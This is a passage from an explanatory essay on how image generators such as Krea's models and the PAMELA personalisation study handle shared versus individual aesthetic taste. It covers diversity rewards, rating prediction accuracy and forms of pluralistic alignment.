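This approach serves one meaning of "wanted", a judgement about which pictures are good. The judges look at generated pictures for a living, a little like Hume's panel, except that Krea appointed itself. The company is at least open about imposing a taste, and users who dislike it can choose another generator. But users can't tell from the word "opinionated" what that taste is, and people who see the pictures in an advertisement never chose the generator. Users also depend on the maker to keep offering it. Krea dropped FLUX.1 Krea from its own tools in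 late 2026, so people who liked using it there now have to run the published model themselves.

### A wide range and ways to steer it

Krea aimed for Krea 2, released in 2026, to cover many styles and let users find their own. Its range comes from the broad training data described earlier. Besides writing a prompt, users can supply one or more reference pictures and set how strongly each should influence the style. They can also use sliders from −100 to 100 to set how stylised, dense and energetic a picture should be, choose from thousands of ready-made moodboards, or train a custom style from a small set of images.

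People can use a reference picture to show a taste they couldn't put into words, but it is hard to separate the picture's style from its content. If someone supplies a painting of a lighthouse and asks for a café in that style, the lighthouse may appear outside the café window. Lee and colleagues describe such leaks of content as one of the most common failures they had to fix.

Someone who types only "a café" does none of this steering, so the prompt expander matters a good deal. To train it, the Krea team had a language model write, for each of many long captions, a short request that a user might have typed. The expander then learned to produce the long caption from the short request. The team included extra artistic pictures in this training and made some prompts lean towards photographs.

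They then trained the expander on the pictures its captions produced. Some scores rewarded attractive pictures and others checked that the caption kept to the request. With only these scores, an expander can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style". The team therefore added a reward for variety. To calculate it, they turned each picture from the same prompt into a list of numbers and measured how far apart the lists were. When they phased this reward out during training, the pictures quickly became less varied once its weight was too small, so they kept it active throughout.

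An invented example shows why the change can be abrupt. Suppose a set of four pictures in the house style scores 0.80 for quality and 0.1 for variety, while a mixed set scores 0.75 and 0.4. If the total score is quality plus w times variety, the mixed set wins when w is above about 0.17, and the house style wins when w is below that. A small change in w around this value can therefore reverse which set training favors, even though the pictures are the same.

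Even with this reward, four cafés in four different cities could score well if all of them were sunlit and spotless. The reward also applies only to the expander. When Lee and colleagues trained the image model itself by reinforcement learning, they relied mainly on a preference model for general aesthetics. They call aesthetic rewards "inherently subjective", but they still pooled the choices of an in-house group with the Bradley–Terry formula. So although the generator was built to avoid one shared taste, it still learned from the pooled taste of that group.

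The team also had a version of the mixing problem when it merged separate copies of the model, each trained for a different visual domain, into one generalist. Merging helped less in the later stages of training because the copies' improvements had begun to conflict. The copies specialized in kinds of picture rather than people's tastes, but the result fits the engineers' earlier complaint about averaging.

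Krea 2 mainly responds to preferences that users express in words or pictures. There is little evidence of how well it does this. Its top-ten place on a public leaderboard shows that voters like its pictures, but doesn't show whether users can get the styles they have in mind. Krea has also published the base version, which it describes as diverse and highly malleable, so that people who want to go further can tune it themselves.

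Its successor leaves less to taste in another way. Krea 3, which came out on 15 October 2026 according to Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026), is mainly for editing pictures the user already has, and Krea advertises that the model changes only what the user asks. If someone supplies a photograph of a café and asks for different chairs, the photograph already sets the light and style. The model still has to determine how the new chairs look, and Krea lists preference optimisation among the topics of its technical report.

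### Predicting one person's ratings

A generator could save users the effort of steering it by learning what each of them likes. Midjourney has offered this since 2024. Users choose between pairs of pictures, and their choices form a profile that influences what the generator makes for them.

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can learn individual taste. They made 5,077 pictures with Flux 2 and Nano Banana, 1,977 imitating art and 3,100 imitating photographs. About 200 people rated them on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", giving roughly 70,000 ratings. Each person rated about 365 pictures, and about 15 people rated each picture. Most large preference collections lack this overlap. With only one rater per picture, nobody can tell whether an unusual rating is due to the rater's taste or the picture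 itself.

The researchers call both the collection and the model they trained on it PAMELA. The model receives the picture, the prompt, a description of the rater (such as age and gender) and a list of numbers that stands for that rater's taste. It learns these numbers during training. For a new person it has none, so it asks for ratings of 15 pictures and borrows numbers from the people who seem most similar. To find them, it summarises each person's taste as

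profile = (r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + rₙvₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the lists of numbers that describe the rated pictures, and r₁ to rₙ are the person's ratings. The model then blends the taste numbers of the five people with the closest profiles.

The table shows how often several models put two pictures in the right order for people who were not in PAMELA's training data. Guessing would give 50%.

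| Model | Order in one person's ratings | Order in the average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| LAION predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |

The LAION predictor hardly beats guessing on these recent pictures. PAMELA predicts individuals best, but it leads HPSv3 by only two percentage points. Some of that lead may come from its training data rather than from personal taste, because PAMELA had trained on other ratings from the same collection and HPSv3 had not. The lead also depends on how many pictures a new person rates. With five instead of 15, PAMELA did no better than HPSv3. With 20 or 25, it did slightly worse than with 15, which is odd if more ratings reveal more about a person.

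A better test of personalisation is to remove the taste numbers from the same model. The researchers did this and averaged the results over their own collection and two others, one of artworks and one of photographs.

| Version of the model | People it trained on | New people |
|---|---|---|
| With taste numbers | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without taste numbers | 71.2% | 71.9% |

Including the rater's identity improved the model's predictions by about two points for people it had trained on. For new people, the borrowed numbers made the predictions worse. Maerten and colleagues kept the full version because, of the personalised versions, it had the smallest difference in accuracy between the two groups. A company with many new users might reasonably prefer the version without rater identity.

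The way the model forms a profile could be part of the problem. Suppose Cara rates every landscape 80 and every portrait 40, and Dan does the opposite. Cara sees five landscapes and ten portraits, while Dan sees ten landscapes and five portraits. For each of them, landscapes contribute 400 to the sum and so do portraits. Cara and Dan therefore get nearly the same profile, although their tastes are opposite. Their profiles would differ if the model used each rating's distance from the person's own average.

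### When two people disagree

Personalisation matters most when two people prefer different pictures from the same pair. A shared score predicts the same choice for both, so it is right in exactly half of these cases. PAMELA was right in 61.4% of them for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people.

These figures are low, but they show that the model has learned something about individuals, since no shared score could do better than 50%. For a new user whose taste conflicts with someone else's, the model is wrong almost as often as it is right. Many of the errors probably involve pictures that a person rated nearly the same, whose order may be little more than chance. When the researchers left out near-ties across the whole test, PAMELA's accuracy rose to almost 80%, but HPSv3's also rose, and the gap between them widened only slightly.

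The studies of faces and paintings found that individual taste is stable and, for art, explains more of the variation in ratings than shared taste does. PAMELA's results don't contradict this, because a consistent taste can still be hard to infer from 15 ratings.

### Pictures made for one person

Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA to tailor pictures to a particular person by changing the prompt, without changing the generator. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev drew each one, and PAMELA scored the pictures for that person. The highest-scoring prompt became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. Six people from the training data then compared the pictures in pairs without knowing how each was made.

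| How the researchers chose the picture | Elo score | Expected wins against the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, for someone else | 1038 | 53% |
| Original prompt | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another shared score | 922 | 37% |

People most liked the pictures made for them, which gained 49 points over the originals. Pictures made for somebody else gained 22 points, so nearly half of the improvement came from shared taste. A picture made for the person judging would be expected to beat one made for another person only 54% of the time. The study had six participants, all of whom had already rated hundreds of pictures, so it can't show that a newcomer would notice any benefit.

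HPSv3 predicted individuals' ratings nearly as well as PAMELA, but people liked the pictures chosen using its score less than the originals.

Personal scores can override a request as well. One prompt asked for raw concrete walls with houseplants and "the contrast of cold gray stone and vibrant life". The researchers had told the language model to keep the content of each prompt, but one person's version moved the plants to a foggy, mystical forest, and another's moved them to a city street at sunset. In the first run, the rewritten prompts for all three people shown asked for warm, golden light. That may reflect the language model's tendencies more than anyone's taste, but a user who wanted cold stone would still have to work around their own profile.

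The researchers repeated the process for each of these people and got similar themes the second time, so the changes weren't random. They also steered towards age groups, and report that pictures for younger people had more saturated colours. They conclude that shared preference models reflect the taste of their main raters, not everyone's. That fits HPD v2 and HPSv3, whose raters were mostly young. But the researchers only show example pictures for this, and don't measure how much the colours differed.

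Some products store preferences as plain text instead. Krea's bots, which Releasebot dates to 3 December 2026, keep notes on what a team liked and follow written house style rules, such as where the logo goes. A team can read these notes and stop a bot from adding more. A wrong profile is much harder to notice when it is stored as a list of learned numbers, because nobody can read those like notes. But people can write down only the preferences they are aware of.

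All these methods target what one person likes, and PAMELA specifically targets what that person likes in the moment. Its raters saw each picture on its own and used a slider to rate how beautiful they found it and how drawn to it they were, but they were not asked again a month later.

### Range, steering and proportion

A developer may want to serve a whole population rather than one user at a time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a language model to serve people who disagree. The model can present the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinions). It can reflect a particular point of view on request (steerable pluralism). Or it can give each answer as often as people in some population do (distributional pluralism).

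The distinction also applies to pictures. Suppose that, for the prompt "a café", 60% of people would like a photograph, 30% a painting and 10% a line drawing.

| Form of pluralism | What the generator would do |
|---|---|
| Range | Include a photograph, a painting and a line drawing in every set of four |
| Steerable | Make a line drawing for anyone who asks for one or supplies an example |
| Distributional | Over many requests, make 60% photographs, 30% paintings and 10% line drawings |

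A generator can succeed at one of these and fail at another. If it draws each picture independently in the 60/30/10 proportions, only about 22% of sets of four will contain all three kinds. If it includes all three in every set, at least a quarter of its pictures will be line drawings, though only 10% of people want them. A generator that always makes photographs unless told otherwise can still be perfectly steerable.

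Krea 2 is mostly an attempt at steerability, and its variety reward adds some range. FLUX.1 Krea offers little range by design, so range would have to come from many companies each selling a model trained to its own taste, which would work only if those tastes differ. A personal model makes steering automatic. None of these systems is designed to match a population's preferences.

A developer could try random dictatorship with PAMELA's ratings, picking one rater at random for each picture and aiming to suit that person's taste. But the ratings come from about 200 people on a rating platform, who aren't a representative sample of any population, and the model's predictions for individuals are still weak.

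To train a generator for range, someone again has to decide which differences count. Pictures of cafés could differ in medium (photograph, painting or drawing), or in whether the café is rich or poor, crowded or empty, Parisian or Ethiopian. Four pictures can't cover all of these differences.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that language models often matched the spread of people's survey answers less well after preference training than before. Image generators seem likely to have the same problem, given how much variety they can lose during that training.

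### Who does the work, and what they miss

Steerability shifts work to users. They have to know that other styles exist, find words or examples for them, and try again when the result is wrong. An art director may enjoy this, but a teacher who needs one picture for a worksheet will probably take the first acceptable result, which will be in the developer's default style however steerable the model is. Moodboards and prompt expanders reduce the work, but only because the company makes more of the choices.

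Personal models can replace a single shared model, but they risk reinforcing the taste a person already has. Ferbach and colleagues' analysis of retraining on picked pictures applies more easily to one person than to a crowd, because it requires all picks to follow one shared score, and the picks of a person whose taste stays the same do. A personal generator that learned only from the picks of someone with a mild preference for cheerful pictures could therefore end up making almost only cheerful ones. That person never asked to stop seeing sombre pictures, but would by then have few chances to pick one.

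No published test shows this happening in a real product, and a company could prevent it by training on a fixed set of ratings, as Maerten and colleagues did. But fixed ratings can go out of date, since the experiments with Impressionist paintings and Kinkade's landscapes suggest that repeated viewing changes what people like. A profile made in January may no longer fit someone's taste by June, and a generator that follows it closely won't show them the pictures that would reveal the change. A generator that offers four pictures at a time could make one of them without using the profile. The user would lose little, and the model would get new data to learn from.
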